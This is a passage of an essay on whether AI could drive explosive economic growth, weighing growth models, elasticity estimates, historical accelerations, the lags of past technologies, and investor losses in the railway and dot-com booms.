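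The numbers behind the argument come from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks, because the estimates also reflect firms' ability to shift tasks from people to machines.

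They first calculate how much GDP would rise if AI made some work free overnight. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, and unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by about 1 percent at 0.3. On their assumptions, cognitive labour accounts for roughly a third of GDP, and making all of it free would raise GDP by about 19 percent.

The 19 percent figure seems very low, and one reason is that it assumes the remaining tasks keep the same workers and machines as before, while the people who did cognitive work do nothing else. If their labour could move to the remaining tasks and be just as useful there, those tasks would have 50 percent more inputs and GDP would rise by 78 percent. The true figure presumably lies between the two, depending on how well office workers can do physical jobs.

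Jones and Tonetti also cite the share of income that goes to owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity below one implies a falling share, because the price of computing falls faster than its quantity rises. But with an elasticity of 0.3, the share would have fallen far more if computers had kept doing the same tasks. A hundredfold rise in computing relative to output would have cut it to less than a ten-thousandth of its former level. The data fit an elasticity of 0.3 only if computers also kept taking over new tasks, which raises their share.

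How quickly machines take over tasks is the hardest thing to measure. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each industry has needed for decades and to estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. By its estimates, the automated share in US private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Combining these shares with official productivity data, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of the TFP growth since then would not have happened. These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If automation was actually half as fast as those answers imply, the minimum gap between the two rates of improvement falls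 from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which automation yields new ideas and new ideas speed up automation. In one version, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth in output per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than with constant growth. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030, nears 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

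In the faster version, feedback is strong enough that a simple equation without weak links would predict a blow-up about 23 years after the start. The simulation takes about 40 years because the last human tasks must be automated first. It also starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual US rate, so at best it describes an economy that switches to the faster pattern later. Small revisions also change the results. In slides from May 2026, Jones gives growth of 13 percent for 2040 in this scenario, up from 9.6 percent in the March paper.

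The long-run outcome depends on whether any tasks will always need people. If machines can never do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. But if AI continues past patterns, the two paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. So even if a few tasks will always need people, that is not a reason to expect slow growth this century.

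### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas make a more limited claim, about the next 10 to 15 years only. They consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a much more reasonable baseline than 10 percent or more. They accept that a standard textbook model can produce an explosion once capital replaces labour, but argue that double-digit growth requires all of the following to hold:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
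- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and development, so technology advances explosively.

Multiplying the probabilities of the five conditions probably understates the chance of double-digit growth. If each had an 80 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 33 percent. But they are not independent, since AI that could automate most of the economy could probably automate much of research too. They are also not all strictly necessary, since investment alone can produce explosive growth if machines can replace workers completely.

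**Speed and reach.** The evidence so far favours Moll and Imas. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that adoption is growing rapidly, but that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all and its effect on overall productivity still appears small. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

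One reply is that growth could take off long before automation is complete, which is why Erdil and Besiroglu don't think bottlenecks rule out explosive growth. In the default simulation in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks, and 30 percent a year once it has automated 50 to 70 percent. Growth also depends heavily on how quickly automation happens. By the ceiling formula, making 30 percent of tasks free can roughly double output at an elasticity of 0.5. That amounts to about 20 percent growth a year if it takes four years, but just under 5 percent, close to Moll and Imas's baseline, if it takes fifteen.

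Physical work is harder to automate quickly because a company can copy software in minutes, but building robots takes longer. Robots could in principle remove this bottleneck, especially if they help to build more robots. This would answer Kording and Marinescu's argument, because the ceiling they describe rises with physical capacity. But building enough robots would take factories, materials and several rounds of production, so this reply is more convincing for the 2040s than for the next five years.

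**What people spend money on.** When one industry becomes much more productive than the rest, its products get cheaper and the slower industries take up a growing share of spending. This is called the Baumol effect. Suppose AI raises output by 30 percent a year in industries that start with half of all spending, while output elsewhere grows 1 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between the two groups' products is 0.5 and workers stay where they are, total growth starts at 15.5 percent but falls to about 7 percent after five years and 3 percent after ten. The fast industries are still growing 30 percent a year, but by then they account for only 7 percent of spending.

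Some of the slow industries sell human contact. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) cites baristas in Washington, who earned about $17 an hour plus tips even though machines can already pour coffee, because customers had become rich enough to pay for a person to do it. Other spending goes on competition in which rivals' efforts cancel out. Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* points out that if two rival firms both use AI to make their advertising more persuasive, their customers gain nothing and GDP does not rise.

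The best reply is that people and firms find ways around whatever is scarce, particularly when it becomes expensive. A hospital that can't hire enough nurses might redesign its wards so that patients need fewer of them, and a family that can't afford a house near work might move if AI lets them work elsewhere. The elasticity could then be much higher over twenty years than over two. On Jones and Tonetti's own formula, making all cognitive work free raises GDP by 19 percent if the elasticity is 0.3, but by a factor of 3.4 if it is 0.75. Nobody has measured the elasticity for changes this large, so it is reasonable to doubt forecasts that apply today's estimates to an economy with AGI. Some scarce things are harder to replace, such as land in a particular place or a service that people value because a human provides it.

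If machines replace workers, wages may no longer pay for most of what the economy produces. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay argues that owners of capital couldn't keep the economy going by spending all their income on more capital, because production would outgrow consumption and profits would collapse. The new capital would then sit unused, like China's empty "ghost cities".

This is a good argument against an economy that only invests, but fast growth doesn't require one. In the earlier example of machines that produce their own cost every year, growth of 20 percent left three quarters of output for people to consume. The owners of the machines could spend some of it, and governments could tax them and distribute the rest. Before governments responded, income could still move to people who spend little of it, and demand could fall short for several years. That could cause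 a recession before the economy grew much larger. The essay treats shortfalls in demand as a short-run problem that governments and central banks can correct. Investment could also fill the gap for a time, as long as investors expect customers eventually.

**Cyber incidents.** Weak links make an economy vulnerable as well as slow to grow. Jones warns that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skill to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory, and that such harm could come sooner than the benefits because breaking one link is enough to disrupt a whole chain. Defenders can use the same AI to find and repair flaws, but they have to protect every link. A single attack would have to be enormous to prevent double-digit growth for long. An economy growing 12 percent a year would make up a loss of 5 percent of output in about six months. Repeated attacks could do more damage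 if they made companies afraid to connect AI to important systems.

The same limits apply to research, where AI might produce hypotheses far faster than people can run experiments or clinical trials. Discoveries in one industry may also fail to help others. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay points out that better ways to make pizza don't necessarily help anyone make hamburgers, so fast progress in one industry need not mean fast progress overall. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) model how AI can also weaken firms' incentive to pursue radical inventions. AI makes these inventions easier but helps competitors replace them sooner, so firms can turn to safer, smaller improvements once AI does enough of the research.

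But AI can work on its own bottlenecks. If experiments are slow, it can try to improve simulations or design automated laboratories. Bazzichi and colleagues contrast Jones and Tonetti's results with the model by Davidson and colleagues, in which fast enough automation leads to a singularity despite bottlenecks. Both results can be correct because they rest on different assumptions about how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks.

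### How fast is fast enough

An equation in Jones and Tonetti's paper makes it possible to compare the two sides. When capital's share of income is stable, and leaving aside other sources of productivity growth, output per person grows at approximately

h + x / (1−σ)

where h is the yearly improvement in people's productivity at the tasks they still do, and x is the share of those tasks that machines take over each year. If x is constant, growth is constant too, however few tasks remain. Growth accelerates only if machines take over a rising share of what is left, and it becomes infinite if they finish the job by some date.

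The table shows how much automation each growth rate would require, using Jones and Tonetti's values of 0.5 percent for h and 0.3 for σ.

| Growth in output per person | Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Share of today's human tasks automated after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 14% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 37% |
| 10% | 6.1% | 61% |
| 30% | 16.5% | 93% |

Jones and Tonetti estimate that private business has historically automated 1.7 percent of its remaining tasks a year, and their computer-industry scenario uses 4 percent. Growth of 10 percent would require 6.1 percent a year, three to four times the historical pace, and explosive growth would require about ten times the historical pace. With an elasticity of 0.5, the requirement for 10 percent growth falls to 4.4 percent, not far above the computer scenario. The equation isn't precise enough to establish how much automation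 is needed. At the historical pace it implies growth of 2.9 percent, and they need a negative contribution from other sources of productivity to match the actual record.

The two camps are closer on theory than their forecasts suggest. Jones thinks growth could explode, but slowly, and Moll and Imas say nothing in standard growth theory rules out double-digit rates. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for bottlenecks and still put the odds of explosive growth at roughly even. Much of the disagreement is about speed. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects earlier automation than Jones does, and therefore growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes the divide largely to how seriously economists take weak links as a constraint.

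Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may differ less in their views of AI than in their prior beliefs. Someone who gives great weight to 150 years of steady growth needs much stronger evidence to expect a break from that trend than someone who doesn't. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) is more optimistic that data can help resolve the disagreement, which it traces to three assumptions whose predictions can already be tested.

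The most useful number would be the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, measured from what firms do rather than from a chatbot's estimates. The elasticity matters almost as much, and one sign of it is how AI's share of income changes as AI gets cheaper. If that share falls, other tasks are probably holding output back. If it keeps rising, AI is either replacing scarcer inputs or spreading to new tasks, and both favour faster growth. Spending on AI is rising quickly, but the share of income going to computers also rose quickly in the late 1990s and has mostly fallen since.

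## What economic history says about accelerations and delays

Growth theory can't predict when growth will accelerate, so forecasters also look for historical precedents. Growth in world output has sped up so much over ten thousand years that extending the trend gives explosive growth within decades. But individual technologies such as steam and electricity took decades to have much effect on productivity.

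### Ten thousand years of acceleration

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, who studied feedback systems, and two colleagues fitted a curve to 2,000 years of world population. The curve had population becoming infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They presumably chose the day as a joke. World population on that date was a little over 8 billion.

The curve did describe the past well, and Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gave it an economic explanation. Each person has a small chance of inventing something useful, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves faster when there are more people. For most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer ones, because population grew until incomes fell back to near subsistence. Together these assumptions make population's growth rate proportional to its size.

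Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, and the fitted line passed close to zero, as the theory requires. When the growth rate is proportional to population, the time left before a blow-up is one divided by the current growth rate. For the 1990 population of 5.3 billion, the line gives growth of 2.8 percent a year, which puts the blow-up 36 years later, in 2026, the same year von Foerster found. Kremer didn't predict a blow-up, because in a fuller version of the model people have fewer children once they are rich enough. The growth rate of world population has in fact roughly halved since the late 1960s.

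Kremer's best evidence that population itself mattered is what happened after rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania around 10,000 BC. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced faster, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03, while the Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang. The probability that the four regions' technology would rank in the predicted order by chance is 1 in 24.

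Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a different shape to two million years of world output. In Hanson's preferred model, growth is exponential within each of three eras. Output doubled every 224,000 years when people hunted and every 909 years when they farmed. It doubles every 6.3 years once the economy is fully industrial, but the transition from farming is gradual and reaches its halfway point in 2020. Growth in each new era was roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as in the era before. If another transition brings a similar jump, the world economy will double every one to two and a half weeks.

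Hanson estimated when the next era of growth would begin from how many doublings earlier eras had lasted. Depending on what one counts, the estimate is 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120. Hanson also checked what the method would have predicted in 1900. One version forecast a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. The preferred version forecast only a 22-fold rise, because it put the halfway point of the industrial transition in about 2060.

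The preferred version has done less well since Hanson published it. Its growth rate halfway between two eras is the average of the two eras' rates, which gives 5 to 6 percent a year for 2020. Actual growth over the previous two decades was under 4 percent.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, starts in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, and ends with world output of $74 trillion in 2019. The technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, builds on the equation

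growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is gross world product, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth rises with output. The equivalent exponent in Kremer's population model is one. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by 46 percent.

The full model adds random shocks, so a plague or an early invention can shift later events by centuries. In one simulated history that starts in 10,000 BC, output explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. When the model starts from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* calculates that the model gives a 50 percent chance of 30 percent growth by 2043.

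When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. The next two data points, 1870 and 1913, were also far above what earlier data implied, while the four since 1990 were below it.

The recent shortfall in growth makes the projected date much later. Without shocks, the time to a blow-up is 1/(B × growth rate), as in the simple equation for a singularity. For a blow-up in 2047, the world economy would have had to be growing by 6.5 percent a year in 2019. With the actual rate of about 3 percent and the same B, the formula gives a date of about 2080.

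Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite on any date and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks. In a version of the model where production uses up natural resources, the acceleration ends in collapse.

### One curve or a few jumps

These curves all rely on rough numbers. Before 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so estimates of world output are largely estimates of population. The usual source for population is an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Kremer argues that Stone Age growth was tiny whatever the exact figures, and that three other sets of estimates give similar results. This is good support for the claim that growth accelerated, but weaker support for any particular curve, because the shape depends on what happened between a few uncertain data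 points.

*Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) rejects the idea that the growth rate was proportional to output until the twentieth century. If no single curve fits, Garfinkel's best guess is that growth within each era was irregular but stayed below some rough maximum. In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Roodman accepted that accelerations may have come in episodes, and that the episodes may all be over. But Garfinkel mainly tested whether B, the power of output to which the growth rate is proportional, equals one, and any B above zero still implies infinite output in finite time. Separate jumps don't imply a calmer future either, since Hanson's model consists of jumps and predicts that the economy will eventually double in a matter of weeks.

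Another participant explained how steady growth in one sector could look like a jump in world growth. If an automated sector doubled every year or two, it would add about 5 percentage points to world growth once it made up a tenth of the economy, and about 10 points a year or two later.

*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that within an era, productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, so its percentage growth rate slowly falls. The yearly amount has increased only rarely, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) adds that professional forecasts fit this pattern better than an exponential one. If these papers are right, we should expect percentage growth to slow gently over the coming decades unless the yearly amount increases again. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the long record a reasonable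 but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems fair.

### A century and a half of steady growth

Whatever the earlier pattern of growth, income per person in the richest countries has grown at a nearly constant rate for about 150 years. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) offers one explanation for both the earlier acceleration and the steady growth since. Until about 1880, more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback ended when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. The number of researchers kept growing, but only fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. AI could restore the feedback, because a richer economy can build more computers even if people don't have more children.

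On this account, steady growth since 1880 is expected without AI and is weak evidence about growth with AI. The account also implies that growth will slow if AI doesn't arrive, as falling population growth reduces the supply of researchers. Davidson considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible this century.

Roodman argues that standard theory explains accelerating growth more easily than steady growth. If output is reinvested in every input, including technology, growth in the model either speeds up or dies away. Economists usually get a constant rate by assuming that some input, such as population, grows at a rate set outside the model. But US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in income per person hardly changed. A rising share of people working in research could have offset the slower population growth, but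 that share can't rise forever.

Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, accepted that growth had accelerated but not that this made 30 percent growth plausible. Davidson had noted that growth rose from 0.3 to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise would have a precedent. Jones replied that this ratio depends on the early growth rate, which nobody knows well. If it was really 0.03 percent, growth rose a hundredfold, and by the same logic 300 percent growth would have a precedent. The change in percentage points, about 3, is much less sensitive to the early rate, and nothing in history resembles a rise of nearly 30 points. At 30 percent a year, incomes would be about 700 times as high after 25 years, while average US income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to survive.

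Davidson answered with an imaginary conversation between two economists in 1600. Growth has already risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, and one of them thinks it could rise tenfold again. The other objects that history only shows growth can rise by 0.3 points, and considers 3 percent absurdly fast. The first economist turned out to be right. Davidson also proposed counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, so that no one could choose a starting rate near zero. These are good replies to anyone who dismisses 30 percent growth as absurd, but they don't show how likely it is.

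In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs in US data of a coming acceleration in growth. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. Whether this fall in cost can speed up the whole economy depends on how easily information can substitute for scarcer things such as labour, energy and materials. If it substitutes easily, spending should shift towards it as it gets cheaper.

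Nordhaus compared changes in prices and consumer spending across 89 categories of goods and services from 1929 to 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest generally lost share of spending, but an approaching acceleration would require them to gain it. Even a shift toward these categories could raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-growing sector. Unbounded growth would also require firms to replace other inputs with information, and Nordhaus noted that productivity growth had not accelerated. He concluded that the singularity is "not near".

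That result agrees with the falling share of income that goes to owners of computers. But these data come from a period when computers could do only a limited range of tasks, and substitution could become much easier once machines can do most of the rest. Nordhaus proposed repeating the tests over time, which is better than relying on a single result because the answer could change within a few years.

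### How long earlier technologies took

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts calculated that steam added little to British productivity growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after Watt's invention. Early engines burned so much coal that many mills kept their water wheels. The larger gains came with high-pressure engines, railways and steamships.

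Electricity was quicker. Paul David's 1990 essay *The Dynamo and the Computer* starts from the first central power stations, which opened in London and New York in 1882. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not reach half until about 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s. David statistically attributed about half of that increase to the spread of electric motors.

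Factory layout delayed the gains from electrification. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts and belts throughout the building, so machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor, which saved some fuel and changed little else. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. These changes required new buildings and new ways of managing work, and an owner whose old factory still worked had little reason to tear it down.

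Computers took about as long to raise productivity growth. The first commercial machines went on sale in the United States in 1951 and the first microprocessor in 1971. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. After 1995, growth in US output per hour nearly doubled, from about 1.5 percent a year to almost 3, but it had slowed again by about 2005.

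By these dates, the delay was 60 to 100 years for steam, about 40 for electricity, and 25 or 45 for computers, depending on which machine you count from. The delays seem to be getting shorter, but three cases with debatable starting dates are poor evidence of a trend. Many investors in railways and the internet lost money during the wait. None of these technologies ever raised a whole economy's annual growth by more than one or two percentage points.

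### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may come from how statisticians measure productivity. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson point out that firms adopting a new technology also invest in intangibles such as redesigned processes and retrained staff. National accounts include the labour and capital used for these investments but mostly miss the know-how they create.

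Suppose 100 workers each produce one unit of goods a year. When a new technology arrives, ten of them stop making goods for three years and reorganise the work instead. This creates know-how worth 10 units a year, but statisticians count only the goods. Each unit of know-how then yields an extra 0.2 units of goods every year.

| Year | Goods (counted) | New know-how (not counted) | Total output | Measured growth | Actual growth |
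|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | −10.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 92 | 10 | 102 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 94 | 10 | 104 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 106 | 0 | 106 | 12.8% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 106 | 0 | 106 | 0% | 0% |

The number of workers never changes, so the last two columns also show growth in output per worker. The official figures show a slump of 10 percent and later a boom of almost 13 percent, although actual growth never exceeded 2 percent. A forecaster would be wrong to take year 1 as proof that the technology had failed, or year 4 as the start of explosive growth.

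Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting the know-how that goes with computers and software raises US total factor productivity 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004, and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The gap widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year. That widening is large compared with normal productivity growth, but far too small to hide an economy growing at 10 percent. They found a small but growing effect for AI itself. They infer the value of the know-how from companies' market value, so a share-price bubble could look like hidden investment.

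### Whether AI will spread faster

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. Two of them earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where "normal" describes how a technology enters society and doesn't imply that its effects are small.

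Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They then ask whether simulated testing or different rules could make trials faster. They therefore predict a delay but not its length, which would depend partly on how governments and companies respond.

A common reply is that AI can speed up its own adoption. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but AGI could plan a reorganisation itself, write the software for it and train the staff. Benjamin Jones warned that replacing so much equipment would be slow and that owners and workers with something to lose would resist. Davidson replied that AI lawyers, doctors and teachers would need little new infrastructure, and that AI could guide less skilled workers through practical jobs. He also argued that where the law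 requires a human professional, that person could approve work done mostly by AI, and that regions with looser rules would prosper, which would give others a reason to copy them.

Davidson also calculated that if everyone could consume what people who spend $1 million a year consume now, average income would rise about 100-fold. That would take 18 years at 30 percent growth. So such an increase doesn't require goods nobody has invented yet. But AI can't supply everyone with the land and human service that rich people also buy.

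Many countries have also been slow to copy existing technology. Benjamin Jones points out that most people live in countries that have failed to make full use of it, where consumption is often 5 to 20 times lower than in the richest countries. These poorer countries have for decades had strong reasons to catch up. Reorganising a company is also an open-ended task, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on tasks where success is easy to check.

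Both sides could be right about different parts of the economy. AI is likely to spread quickly where one worker or a new company can use it without anyone's permission, as in programming, and slowly where a hospital, a regulator or an electricity grid has to change first. New companies can design their work around AI from the start, as the builders of new factories did with electric motors, but they need time to win customers from established firms.

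### What a handful of cases can support

Economic history contains two great accelerations, farming and industry, and the estimated chance of another depends heavily on whether the time between them is measured in years or in doublings of output. If accelerations arrive at random over the years, two in ten thousand years imply about a 1.5 percent chance of another by 2100. But the world economy changes far more in a century now than it did in the Stone Age, so it may make more sense to count doublings. In Hanson's preferred model, the hunting and farming eras lasted 8.9 and 7.6 doublings, which implies roughly a one-in-eight chance of an acceleration per doubling. At 3 percent growth, the economy will double about three more times by 2100, which raises the chance to about one in three. The two estimates differ by a factor of about twenty, and neither uses any information about AI.

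Steam, electricity and computers are better documented, and their history makes it reasonable to expect some delay between advances in AI's capabilities and gains in measured productivity. It can't show whether that delay will last five years or forty, because past delays varied so much and none of those technologies could do the work of reorganising firms. Economists also study these three because they eventually raised productivity, so this biased sample can't show how often a long wait ends without a gain.

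## Past investment booms and who earned the returns

A technology can transform an economy while many of its investors lose money. This happened with British railways in the 1840s and with telecom networks and internet companies in the late 1990s. Use of railways and the internet kept growing after share prices collapsed, so a forecaster could have correctly predicted that growth and still lost money investing in it.

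### British railways in the 1840s

Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so its approvals show how fast Britain's railway boom grew. Parliament authorised 91 miles of new line in 1843, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, calculates that spending on railways peaked in 1847 at £43.9 million, or 7.3 percent of GDP. Individual investors supplied almost all the money. Odlyzko estimates that the whole boom cost the equivalent of $4 to $5 trillion for the modern US economy.

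Railway share prices peaked two years before railway spending did. The best-known index of railway shares fell 64 percent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, according to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012). The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland line, which had an original price of £50, rose to £120 and fell to £20 by late 1849. Construction continued because companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return was better than abandoning it. Investment in 1850 was still higher than in any year before 1845.

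| | Miles open | Capital invested so far | Revenue in the year | Revenue per mile | Revenue per £100 of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,441 | £88.5m | £6.1m | £2,499 | £6.90 |
| 1848 | 5,345 | £204.4m | £9.8m | £1,833 | £4.80 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £245.8m | £12.7m | £1,918 | £5.20 |
| 1855 | 8,280 | £297.6m | £20.5m | £2,476 | £6.90 |
| 1860 | 10,433 | £348.1m | £26.4m | £2,530 | £7.60 |

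The first four columns of figures come from Odlyzko's data. Railway revenue and invested capital both more than tripled in the ten years after 1845, so each £100 invested brought in no more revenue than before. Running costs had to be paid out of the £6.90 that each £100 brought in. Revenue per £100 dipped in 1848 partly because money was tied up in unfinished lines.

Investors had expected much more. Promoters promised that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year, or £10 for every £100 invested. Costs were 50 to 100 percent higher, and most of the new lines seem to have earned only £1,000 to £1,500 a mile, or £2.50 to £5 per £100. Many histories blame fraud, above all by George Hudson, the "Railway King", who falsified accounts and stole from shareholders. Odlyzko argues that false accounts hid the poor results for a while but did not cause them. Profits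 also plunged at honest, well-run companies, because they too had built branches and bought other lines.

Much of the gain went to customers. Railway freight revenue rose more than sixfold between 1845 and 1860, and businesses would not have paid for the transport unless it was worth at least the price to them. Landowners also gained from the high land prices that helped make British lines so expensive. People who bought shares at the end of 1849 did well too, since prices were lower then than at any later time that century. *The Economist* wrote in 1855 that the railways were an honour to the country but commercially "great failures".

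### Electricity, cars and the internet

The record for electricity and cars is less clear, because wars and depressions also moved share prices. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) quotes figures from *The Economist* showing that the whole stock market, adjusted for inflation, fell 70 percent from a peak in 1901 to 1920, and 80 percent in the three years after 1929. American power companies were investing roughly 1 percent of GDP a year in the late 1920s. Samuel Insull's heavily indebted group of electricity companies collapsed in 1932, yet by 1940 Americans were using far more electricity than in 1929. The number of cars on American roads also rose, but most carmakers failed. The country had more than 250 carmakers in 1909 and about ten by the early 1940s.

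The internet boom is better evidence, because technology shares fell much further than the rest of the market. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and was back at its 1996 level by October 2002. Internet use grew throughout. Pástor and Veronesi report that the number of web servers rose from about 23,000 in mid-1995 to 30 million in mid-2001 and 65 million in mid-2005.

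The largest losses on physical investment came from long-distance fibre-optic cables in the United States, which cost around $100 billion. This spending was spread over several years and totalled about 1 percent of one year's US GDP, so the railway mania was far larger relative to the size of its economy. European phone companies spent a similar sum at government auctions of radio frequencies for 3G mobile networks, so governments collected part of the technology's expected value before customers had begun using it.

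Many of the fibre networks never made a profit for their original backers but greatly reduced the cost of internet access, according to Duke University. More than half of listed dot-com companies went bankrupt or disappeared. Some of the biggest winners were firms that used the networks but had not paid to build them. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) gives the examples of Google and Facebook, which learned to earn money from advertising in the years after the crash.

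### Why investors can lose when a technology works

A hypothetical example shows how the losses arise. A network costs $100 million to build and $2 million a year to run. It can carry all the traffic between two cities, for which customers pay $20 million a year. A single owner would earn 18 percent a year on the construction cost. Three companies each expect to win the market, so all three build a network.

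| | Total revenue | Profit per network, before interest | Return on the $100m cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | $20m | $18m | 18% |
| Three networks, same prices | $20m | $4.7m | 4.7% |
| Three networks, prices halved | $10m | $1.3m | 1.3% |
| Ten years later, three times the traffic | $30m | $8m | 8% |

Prices fall because carrying extra traffic costs almost nothing, so each company would rather cut its price than leave its network idle. Customers save $10 million a year. If each company borrowed half its costs at 6 percent, it owes $3 million a year in interest and goes bankrupt. If new owners then buy each network for $20 million, they earn 6.7 percent a year at first and 40 percent once traffic has tripled. The original owners were right that demand would grow, but their debts came due ten years too early.

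American railroad companies had borrowed to build new lines by selling bonds, and many went bankrupt when investors stopped buying them in 1873. One of New York's biggest banks also failed, which set off a financial panic. British railway companies relied more on shares, which don't have to be repaid, and the major lines cut their dividends but kept paying them. Global Crossing, a fibre company, listed assets of $22 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in 2002, and a Singapore company later bought a 61.5 percent stake for $250 million.

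Whether AI investment leads to losses on this scale also depends on who invests. *Is the stock market really in an "AI bubble"?*, an article from the Shanghai business school CEIBS, points out that mature, highly profitable companies pay for much of today's AI investment but did not usually build the early railways. Such companies can wait longer for revenue, but competition can still reduce what they earn.

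### How much innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how the gains from innovation divide between innovators and everyone else. He counted as innovators' profits only what firms earn from new technology beyond an ordinary return on capital, and concluded that firms keep a minuscule fraction of the total gain. In a 2004 version, he estimated that fraction at 2.2 percent for US business outside farming between 1948 and 2001.

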